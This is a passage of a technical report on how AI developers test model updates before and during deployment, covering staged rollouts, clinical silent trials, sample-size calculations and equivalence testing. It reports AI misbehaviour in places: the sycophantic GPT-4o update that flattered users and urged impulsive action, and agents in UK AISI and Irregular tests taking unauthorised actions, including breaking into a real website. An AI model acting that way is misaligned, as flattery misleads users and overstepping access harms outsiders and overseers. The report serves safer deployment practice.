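| Shadow run | Nobody, as long as the new version cannot act | Old and new outputs for the same live input | Too many harmful or failed outputs | Inputs in an unexpected format, missing data, a new mix of requests |
| Canary release | A small share of users or servers | Crashes, delays, error messages and filter flags | An alarm that restores the old version | Faults in the real chips, tools or filters |
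| A/B test | Randomly chosen users | The difference in outcomes between two groups | A limit on harm, agreed beforehand | Changes in how people use or react to the product |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users | The same signals, checked before each step | A failed check at any step | Faults that need heavy traffic or an unusual kind of user |

In a shadow run, both versions get the same live input, so the developer can compare them request by request. But the user responds to the old version's answer, so a shadow run of a chatbot covers only one reply at a time, as replay usually does.

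Agents are harder to test in shadow runs. If the new version tries to delete a file that the old version would have kept, the developer has to block the deletion and can then only guess what the agent would have done next. If nobody blocks the deletion, the trial affects a user.

A canary release works best for faults that are common and easy to detect. Software can compare crashes or error messages between the canary group and everyone else within minutes, and restore the old version without waiting for an engineer. But the group has to include the conditions that cause the fault. If all the canary servers use one make of chip, they can't reveal a problem on another. Anthropic's canary groups in 2025 did not stop the three serving faults described earlier.

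An A/B test assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a developer who sees more complaints from users of the new version can rule out causes that would affect both groups, such as a news event or the day of the week. Of the methods so far, this is the best suited to measuring how an update changes people's behaviour, for example whether they start to rely on a chatbot for decisions they used to discuss with friends. The test must run long enough for their behaviour to change.

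In a staged rollout, a developer might release an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. Before each increase, the developer needs to wait for results and to have specified which results would stop the rollout. Expanding on a fixed timetable regardless of the results only delays any harm from the update.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Some of the clearest evidence on shadow runs comes from medicine, where researchers call them silent trials. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. The researchers hoped it would spare other infants painful, invasive tests.

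The team measured the model's performance with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data. From August to December 2020, the team ran it on new patients without showing the predictions to their doctors, and it scored 0.50. It classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

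The new patients were younger on average, and more of them had an obstruction on the right side. The researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the score rose only to 0.51, and further adjustments to these two factors brought it to at most 0.57. They then found that the original images had been JPEGs, while many of the new ones were PNGs. Passing the new images through the same cropping and contrast steps did not help. When they also saved the images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85.

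The file format therefore accounted for most of the failure, even though a doctor might have seen little difference between the images. In a second silent trial, a version retrained on the extra data scored 0.91 on 711 further kidneys. The second trial matters because the researchers had used the first both to find the fault and to check the repair. In the second trial, the retrained model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but correctly cleared only 54% of the others.

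Other silent trials found smaller losses. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 5,882 appointments, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. Prostate scans, for example, rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training period to 5% during the trial.

Language models can lose accuracy in live use too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that reads medical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.92 for current side effects on 263 stored notes, but 0.72 during three months of silent use on 884 new ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable,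 because the live score pools judgements about severity, cause and certainty. But the system scored 0.92 or 0.93 on each of those judgements with the stored notes, so the pooling probably does not explain most of the fall.

Gallifant and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the patients and in how staff write notes. They then ran a separate randomised study to see whether the system helped people. Using it, 17 research staff reduced their median time per note from 428 seconds to 242.

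Google's study of eye screening in Thailand shows how much can go wrong when an accurate model is used in clinics. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a specialist's opinion could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could identify signs of diabetic eye disease in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system.

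The developers had trained the system on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses often worked quickly in badly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed the results, and one nurse described screening only ten people in two hours.

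A shadow run could have revealed the high rejection rate, but not how long nurses would spend retaking photographs or how many patients would lose a day's work. While the study was still running, its organisers changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed each rejected image with the patient's records before anyone had to travel, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, found an accuracy of 94.7% for disease that threatened sight. The model's diagnostic accuracy therefore seems to have held up well in real clinics, although the laboratory figure was a poor guide to whether people would get a quick answer.

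The medical evidence is still limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 suitable studies of clinical AI after development, and few of these followed systems in live use. Most hospital models are also easier to check than chatbots because the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as whether a child has the operation. With a chatbot, someone usually has to read the conversation and decide whether the answer was harmful.

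### CrowdStrike's missing input

The Toronto researchers found their mismatch before it affected any patient, whereas the security company CrowdStrike found one in July 2024 only after it had crashed customers' computers around the world. CrowdStrike's failure didn't involve a language model, but a change to a prompt or a filter could cause a very similar one.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for attacks, and the company regularly sends it files of new detection rules. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, while the software supplied only 20 values. The company's tests missed the discrepancy because every test rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. The first few rules sent to customers also had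 a wildcard there and worked.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that included a criterion for the 21st field. An automated checker had approved it on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. The failure affected millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows installations to come back online, so a company can't always undo a bad release just by withdrawing it.

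CrowdStrike (2024) already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, beginning with its own computers, but it did not do this for the rule files, which it regarded as data rather than code. An AI company might similarly distinguish between a new model, which goes through weeks of tests, and a new system prompt, which an engineer can change in minutes. The outdated instructions that xAI added to Grok show how much damage a prompt change can do.

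A canary release to even a few hundred machines would very probably have caught the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain common type of notification. A simple offline test that loaded the actual file into the actual software would also have caught it. CrowdStrike had run such a test with a sample rule when it created the rule type, but did not repeat it for each new rule.

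The company has since adopted both remedies. It now tests every new rule, checks that the number of inputs matches, and includes tests in which no field has a wildcard. New rules go first to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

### How many uses it takes to find a rare harm

A fault that crashes every computer shows up at once, but many harms from AI occur in a tiny share of replies. If a harm has probability p in each use, and uses are independent, the probability of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial:

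(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For example, if none of 10,000 replies is harmful, the true rate is probably below about 30 per 100,000. The developer in the first section's example, who would tolerate at most 10 per 100,000, would need about 30,000 replies, none of them harmful.

The formula also gives the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once. At 35 per 100,000, roughly the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, a trial needs about 8,600 replies. That many replies would contain three cases on average, so in a canary release or A/B test the developer usually learns about the problem after it has reached somebody.

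Detecting an increase takes many more uses than seeing one case. To compare an old rate p₁ with a new rate p₂, when both are small, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

uses. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Rate of harm | Uses for a 95% chance of one case | Uses per group to detect a doubling |
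|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 35 in 100,000 | 8,600 | 67,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 235 million |

Large companies can reach some of these numbers quickly. If a chatbot gives 10 million replies a day and an update doubles the rate of a harm from 35 to 70 per 100,000 replies, a one-day trial on 1% of the traffic would produce 100,000 replies, enough to detect the change. The trial would cause about 35 additional cases, compared with about 3,500 if the company had released the update to everyone for that day.

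The same trial would have to run for 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a harm that occurs once in 10 million replies. Waiting that long makes little sense for a harm such as usable help with a weapon, especially as the trial would have to let the harm happen in order to detect it. A small hospital has the same difficulty with much more common events, and *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* advises that the length of a silent trial should depend partly on how often the outcome occurs. Five months were enough for the Toronto team because 26% of the kidneys in its first trial were obstructed.

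These figures are minimums because they assume the developer recognises every case. If a monitor misses half of them, the trial needs twice as many replies to have the same chance of catching one. False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in 100,000 replies, compared with 35 genuine cases, so people would have to check the flagged replies.

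Replies from the same person also resemble each other. If users send m messages each, and the correlation between two messages from one user is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.95, so the 67,000 in the table becomes about 131,000. Frequent checking, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely. A team that looks at the results five times, and stops the update if any look shows harm that is significant at the usual 5% level, has about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless update. That may be acceptable in a safety trial, but the team should decide this beforehand, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away the first bad result.

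### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A harmful update can pass an A/B test even when the test has enough users and the right configuration. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone.

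OpenAI later concluded that the combination had weakened the main reward signal in training, and that this signal had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The new version flattered people and could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns about users' mental health.

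Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it chose to release it.

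The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company monitored the new version over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

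The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn better ratings, so the model unsurprisingly did well on a test that counted them. A user who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant will give that answer a thumbs-up. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

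OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. If it had sampled conversations from the A/B test and checked how often the model endorsed a foolish or dangerous idea, it might well have noticed the change without exposing more users to it. Some of the harm might still have been hard to see in a short trial. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

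A slower rollout might have limited the damage. OpenAI took about one day to reach everyone and another two to recognise the problem. If it had stopped at 10% of users for those two days, far fewer people would have received the flattering version. But fewer people would have complained, and OpenAI might have taken longer to notice a pattern.

The software developer Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. He is right that the testers' unease deserved more weight. But a developer can't cancel every update that feels slightly off, since almost any change in style will bother somebody. A more practical response is to delay the release for a few days, ask the testers for examples of what bothers them, and turn those examples into a test.

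OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some updates early and comment on them.

### When realistic tests cause harm

One objection to testing in realistic conditions is that a failure has real consequences. In the summer of 2026, during the UK AISI tests described earlier, agents with internet access took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation started, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained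 it within about an hour.

The security company Irregular had a similar incident in tests that it meant to run offline. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and one of OpenAI's models broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Irregular has reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

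Unlike UK AISI, Irregular had tried to keep its agents offline, and its error was another case of a test that didn't match its description. Less ambitious and less realistic tests can therefore be dangerous too.

Isolation is the most obvious precaution, but testers need to confirm that it works. Before a run, they can try to reach an outside address from within the test environment and check that the attempt fails. They can also give fictional targets web addresses that no real organisation can own because the internet's naming rules reserve them for examples.

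Simulated tools, which UK AISI used for GPT-6 Astra, are safer because they protect real systems even if the agent ignores its instructions. But as with replay, the simulation has to be convincing.

A third option is to connect the agent to real systems with limited permissions. It might read a test account's messages and draft replies without being able to send them, or make purchases only up to a small sum. These limits change the tools in the configuration, so the result won't match the final product exactly. But the developer can still record every action the agent attempts, and an attempt to email a customer's records to a stranger reveals a problem even if the email is blocked. The test can't show how the agent would have responded to the stranger's reply.

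A developer can combine these precautions by widening the agent's permissions in steps, as a staged rollout widens the group of users. The agent could start with simulated tools, move to shadow mode on live requests, and then serve a small canary group whose users must confirm each important action. By the time it can act alone, the tested configuration would be almost the same as the deployed one. OpenAI has said it will review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, along with the rules for passwords, monitoring and stopping a run.

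Realistic trials also raise the question of consent. In the Thai clinics, patients consented to careful observation and medical supervision. In the larger study of 7,651 patients, specialists also checked every image, so a mistake by the system was less likely to harm anyone.

Shadow runs usually face lighter requirements because they don't change anyone's treatment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service that hospital governance teams could approve as an evaluation of an existing service. The researchers hid the predictions from doctors and anonymised the data. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though reviewers must still decide whether the software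 counts as a medical device.

Hiding predictions can also be ethically awkward. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent use complicates informed consent, since a model may predict a patient's sepsis without alerting anyone who could treat it. Early in a trial, nobody knows whether the predictions are any good, and the Toronto model's first ones would have been worthless. Keeping a model's warnings from doctors becomes harder to justify as evidence builds up that the model works. Researchers can decide in advance how much evidence would end the silent phase.

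With chatbots, consent can make a trial less representative. People who volunteer for an early version, as in OpenAI's alpha phase, may be more experienced and less vulnerable than the average user. A random sample gives a better estimate of the harm but includes people who did not agree to the risk. It seems reasonable to use random samples for updates that have already passed offline tests for the relevant harms, and to ask for explicit consent when a trial could foreseeably hurt someone. Neither arrangement protects outsiders who have no chance to refuse, such as the owner of the website that OpenAI's model broke into during Irregular's test. Their protection depends on what the testers allow the agent to reach.

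## When a full retest can be skipped: showing that two configurations are equivalent

A company with many configurations can't repeat every offline test and live trial for each one. Suppose it runs one model on three types of chip, with two context lengths and four effort settings, in three products, each with a standard or a relaxed filter. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 configurations, all with the same weights. If a full evaluation takes a day and the company runs one at a time, testing a new checkpoint would take almost five months, and the company might well have replaced it by then. Developers therefore have to reuse some results, and they need evidence that the untested configurations behave like the tested ones.

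### Covering every pair of settings

Pairwise testing needs fewer runs because it only requires every pair of settings to occur together at least once. In this example, 12 runs are enough. Each cell below lists one run's product, context length and filter.

| Effort | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Chat, long, relaxed | Coding, short, relaxed | API, short, standard |
| Medium | Coding, short, standard | API, long, standard | Chat, short, relaxed |
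| High | API, short, relaxed | Chat, short, standard | Coding, long, standard |
| Maximum | Chat, long, standard | Coding, long, relaxed | API, short, standard |

Covering every pair of settings takes at least 12 runs, because four effort settings and three chips already form 12 pairs. A fault that appears whenever chip B handles a long context would show up in two of the runs. But if the fault also requires high effort, it won't appear in any of the 12 runs, because the only run with chip B at high effort has a short context. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 36 runs.

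Pairwise testing therefore relies on the assumption that faults depend on only a few settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in conventional software between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* adds that failures in medical devices involved one to four variables, and that no failure in thousands of reports involved more than six. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough and suggests covering all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance. With the five factors in this example, covering every combination of four would take at least 72 runs, half of the full set.

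These findings may not apply to learned models. In conventional software, a fault often appears only under a specific condition, such as NIST's example of an altitude of zero and a volume below 2.2, and a single run that meets the condition reveals the fault. In a language model, a setting is more likely to change the rate of harm, so each of the 12 runs would need many prompts. The effect can also depend on the model and the type of harm. For example, map-reduce made Llama 4 less sycophantic and Opus 4.6 more so.

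Pairwise testing also covers only the factors that somebody has listed. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning occurred only after a pause of more than an hour, which few test plans would include as a setting. NIST's evidence probably applies best to the ordinary software around a model, such as routing rules and permissions. For the model's own behaviour, the 12 runs are a low-effort way to look for problems, but they are weak evidence that the other 132 configurations are safe.

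### Checking that the files are identical

A developer could skip some behavioural tests by proving that nothing relevant has changed. The simplest proof uses a hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. Matching hashes therefore show that the tested and released weight files are identical. They don't show that a server loaded the file, or which prompt and settings it used.

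A configuration record lists the versions of the weights, serving software, settings, prompts, tools, filters and routing rules, with a hash for each file. If the tested and deployed records are accurate and match, the developer knows that all the listed entries are the same. Reading the values from the running system is safer than taking them from the release plan. This comparison could have caught OpenAI's accidental reduction of GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time. The record should also include the complete input that reaches the model, because Grok's outdated instructions were not in its approved system prompt.

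Outsiders also need a reason to believe the record, and hardware attestation can supply one. Some chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with that key. By checking the signature, an auditor can confirm that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, but not the company that runs the server. The signature doesn't cover a system prompt that arrives later, unless the program measures and reports it. The signature also doesn't prove that every user's request goes to the machine the auditor checked.

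Two configurations can behave differently even if their records match perfectly. The same files can give different answers on another chip or, as Thinking Machines showed, in a larger batch. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of reasoning models in which changes that should in theory have made no difference altered accuracy by up to 9%. A model that searches the web can also give different answers because the web has changed. Matching records are good evidence against an accidental edit, but they can't replace tests of how the system behaves on its actual hardware and with its actual users.

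### Comparing the outputs

When the files differ, or an outsider can't see them, testers can compare the outputs instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. They collect several replies to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the service in question, then calculate

MMD = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

where P and P′ are two replies from the trusted copy, Q and Q′ are two from the service, and E means the average. The function k measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which they have the same token.

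For example, suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but a reply from the trusted copy and one from the service match at only 10. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4, whereas identical distributions would give a value near zero. To see whether the 4 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the result is 4 or more.

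With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against several kinds of altered model. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

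Other researchers have since developed tests for different kinds of access:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a reference model that the auditor can fully inspect. Its prompts are meant to look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest host can't send only the auditor's requests to the genuine model.
- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some services report. It checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.
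- *DiFR* (2025) relies on a shared seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. With the same seed, the service should produce almost the same tokens as the verifier's copy, which leaves a host much less room to substitute another model.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) assumes that a user can only send prompts and choose the temperature, and aims to detect changes at minimal cost.

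These tests are useful for detecting changes, especially for hosts and auditors who would not otherwise be told about them. But a detected difference may be harmless, and replies to ordinary prompts reveal little about how a system handles dangerous ones. A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

### Showing that a difference is small enough

Equivalence testing assumes that the versions differ too much unless the evidence shows otherwise. The developer first chooses an equivalence margin m, such as Gringras's 2 percentage points. The usual method combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase of m or more and the other to rule out an equally large decrease. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits the procedure to Schuirmann and Westlake. With a 5% error rate, the versions pass if the 90% confidence interval for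 their difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

Two configurations can pass an equivalence test despite a real difference between them, as long as the difference is smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared models' accuracy in the two languages with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed statistically detectable gaps, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so they still passed. Whether such a result is reassuring depends on the margin, and 10 points would be far too wide for a test of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons.

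The number of prompts required can be surprisingly large. Suppose both versions fail on p = 5% of prompts and the developer chooses a margin of one percentage point. If each version gets its own random sample of prompts, each needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m² = 8.57 × 0.095 / 0.0001 ≈ 8,100

prompts. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The 1.282 gives two truly equal versions an 80% chance of passing, with a 10% risk of a false failure on each side.

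Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a formula with 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would give about 5,900 prompts. That is enough to show that the new version is not worse by a point or more, which is often what matters for safety. But if the developer also wants to show that the new version is not better by a point or more, two equal versions would pass only about 60% of the time, so Singh's sample sizes are somewhat too low for such claims.

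Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the work a great deal. The requirement then becomes

n = 8.57 × d / m²

where d is the share of prompts on which one version fails and the other doesn't. If 1% of prompts fail only in the old version and 1% only in the new one, d is 2% and about 1,700 prompts are enough. If failures in the two versions are unrelated, d is 9.5% and the answer is 8,100 again. Across 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that using the same questions typically cut the requirement to about a quarter.

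Halving the margin quadruples the sample, to about 32,500 prompts per version in the original example. A small real difference also makes equivalence harder to prove. If the new version fails on 5.5% of prompts, which is still within the one-point margin, each version would need about 24,600 prompts. For a harm that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, with a margin of 5 in 100,000, each version would need about 685,000 prompts. Equivalence testing is therefore practical for fairly common failures, but rare and severe harms need tests designed to find them.

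The margin has to suit the harm in question. In the example, a one-point margin would allow a fifth more failures. Losses within the margin can also accumulate. Five updates that each add 0.9 points would almost double the original failure rate. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version, as well as with the last release, would prevent this.

People often claim equivalence without doing any of this. Singh examined 16 such claims about compressed models in papers, model descriptions and company documentation. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with the individual results a reader would need to check the claim. The models may well be equivalent, but a score within half a point of the original does not prove it.

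### Cases that worked before the update

Two versions of a model can have the same average score when new failures cancel out improvements. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measured negative flips as a share of all cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure them as a share of formerly correct answers, which is closer to what an existing user would notice. They compared successive open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K.

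| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct before | Of these, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

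Llama 3.1 answered incorrectly more than a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions its predecessor had got right, but it also got about 260 right that its predecessor had missed, so its average score barely changed. Even Gemma 2, a much better model overall, lost almost a quarter of its predecessor's correct answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these losses, called negative flips, where the overall improvement was smaller. An update that barely changes the average score may therefore be among the more disruptive.

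Some flips are only noise, because a model that is unsure of an answer can get it right once and wrong the next time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked the same two Llama models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of questions became reliably easier and 10.3% reliably harder. Accuracy fell in physics and rose in law, psychology and economics. The small overall rise in Cacioli's test and the small fall in Sheng and Lu's may just reflect different questions and settings, but many individual answers changed in both tests.

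Running each prompt once is a poor way to identify reliable changes. In Cacioli's study, a quarter of the changes that appeared in single runs were not reliable, and single runs missed 42% of the reliable ones. A developer could first run every prompt once, then repeat the prompts on which the model appeared to do worse and a sample of the rest.

The same calculation can help show whether average performance has changed. Kübler and colleagues look only at the prompts on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If 30 prompts fail only in the new version and 10 only in the old one, the new version is probably worse, because if the versions were equally good, 30 or more of those 40 failures would fall on the new one only about once in 900 tests. With enough questions, their method detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. But if 30 prompts failed only in the new version and 30 only in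 the old one, the method would find no loss, even though 30 prompts had started to fail.

Most of this research measures correct answers, not safety. The problem could matter more for safety because harms differ in severity. If an update stops a model from giving 20 rude replies but makes it give 20 sets of instructions for a poison, its overall failure rate stays the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a related loss, in which a manipulated input can fool the new model but not the old one. Developers should therefore read the new failures, or at least count them by type of harm, before declaring two versions equivalent.

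### Matching the retest to the change

In change-impact analysis, a common method in software engineering, engineers work out what a change could affect and retest those parts. The table applies this method to a language-model product. Its last column is a judgement based on how earlier changes failed, since no study has established the minimum retest for each type of change.

| Type of change | What it can affect | Smallest defensible retest |
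|---|---|---|
| Page layout, with the model's input unchanged | How people use the product | Confirm that the complete input is identical, then monitor use |
| Faster serving software that should give the same results | Rounding, and faults on particular chips | Compare old and new outputs on every chip type, then run a canary release under normal traffic |
| Number format or rounding method | Refusals and bias, in either direction | Give the original and the new copy the same safety prompts |
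| New hosting company | Settings, chat template, tools and filters | Compare outputs and tool calls, and confirm that the filters are on |
| System prompt | Tone, refusals and sycophancy | Run safety prompts through the whole product, including the kinds of message its users send |
| New tool or wider permissions | Actions, leaks and exposure to hostile content | Test complete tasks with simulated tools and hidden instructions |
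| Safety filter | Harmful replies that get through and harmless ones it blocks | Run it on fresh answers from the current model |
| More reasoning time | Dangerous abilities and refusals | Repeat the ability tests that were close to a threshold, and a set of refusals |
| Further training or a new checkpoint | Potentially everything | Repeat the main safety tests and replay, with the filters on the new answers as well |

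The row on serving software covers changes that engineers often describe as lossless. Kübler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change: faster code for the same calculation, methods that provably keep the same probabilities, and methods such as quantization that alter the results. This distinction helps to decide how much to test, but in practice rounding or a bug can alter the results of the first two kinds as well.

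The analysis can fail if engineers misunderstand the change. In 2025, Anthropic removed its TPU workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed a different fault. Training that seems narrow can also affect a model's output on unrelated subjects. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for their test to detect. The change was not necessarily harmful, but it is a reason to test more than the subject of the training.

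A short general safety test after every change would offer some protection against wrong assumptions. Developers should also test all the changes in a release together, because Anthropic's 25-word limit in Claude Code caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

### Urgent fixes and returning to an old version

Retesting can itself cause harm if it delays a fix. Suppose a faulty product gives 3,500 harmful replies a day and a full retest of the repair takes two days. Waiting would allow 7,000 more. If there is a 5% chance that the repair introduces a new fault, which would cause 20,000 harmful replies a day for three days before anyone noticed, releasing it at once has an expected cost of

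0.05 × 20,000 × 3 = 3,000

harmful replies. On these figures, the company should release the repair immediately and test it afterwards. The estimate of 5% is the weak point, because engineers working in a hurry may be too confident in their own repair.

If the company can return to an earlier version that it has already tested, the harmful replies stop during the retest and users lose only the new version's improvements. OpenAI did this with the flattering GPT-4o update, but restoring the previous version took about a day. Even a company with an old version ready may therefore need a quick temporary measure, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt.

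Returning to an old version doesn't always solve the problem. A newly discovered jailbreak may work on the old version too, and CrowdStrike's customers couldn't use a corrected file while their computers kept crashing. An old test result can also go out of date. If the company restores last month's weights but keeps this month's tools and filters, nobody has tested that combination. The company needs to save the whole configuration and check periodically that it still runs.

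A company might send only the riskiest requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending back 10% of requests based on signals such as the new model's low confidence. Their alternative signal, which compared the two models, raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one case, made no difference in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third. They also chose the signals after seeing the results. The approach is not yet reliable enough for an emergency.

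When no safe earlier version exists, restricting the product is usually better than retraining the model in a hurry. Engineers can switch off a tool, remove a permission or tighten a filter. These changes are easier to test quickly because they mostly remove abilities, although a stricter filter could block advice that someone in a crisis needs. A short test of the fault and of essential uses, followed by a brief release to a small group of users, would catch the most obvious mistakes. The company can then run the full retest while the restriction is in place.

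## Testing rules in aviation, vehicles, medical devices and defence

Regulators of aircraft, cars, medical devices and weapons also have to decide which tests a developer must repeat after a change. They wrote most of their rules for conventional software, in which engineers can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code.

The rules differ in legal force. A regulation binds everyone it covers. Official guidance normally describes one acceptable way to comply, and a company may propose another. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

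### Airborne software and the target computer

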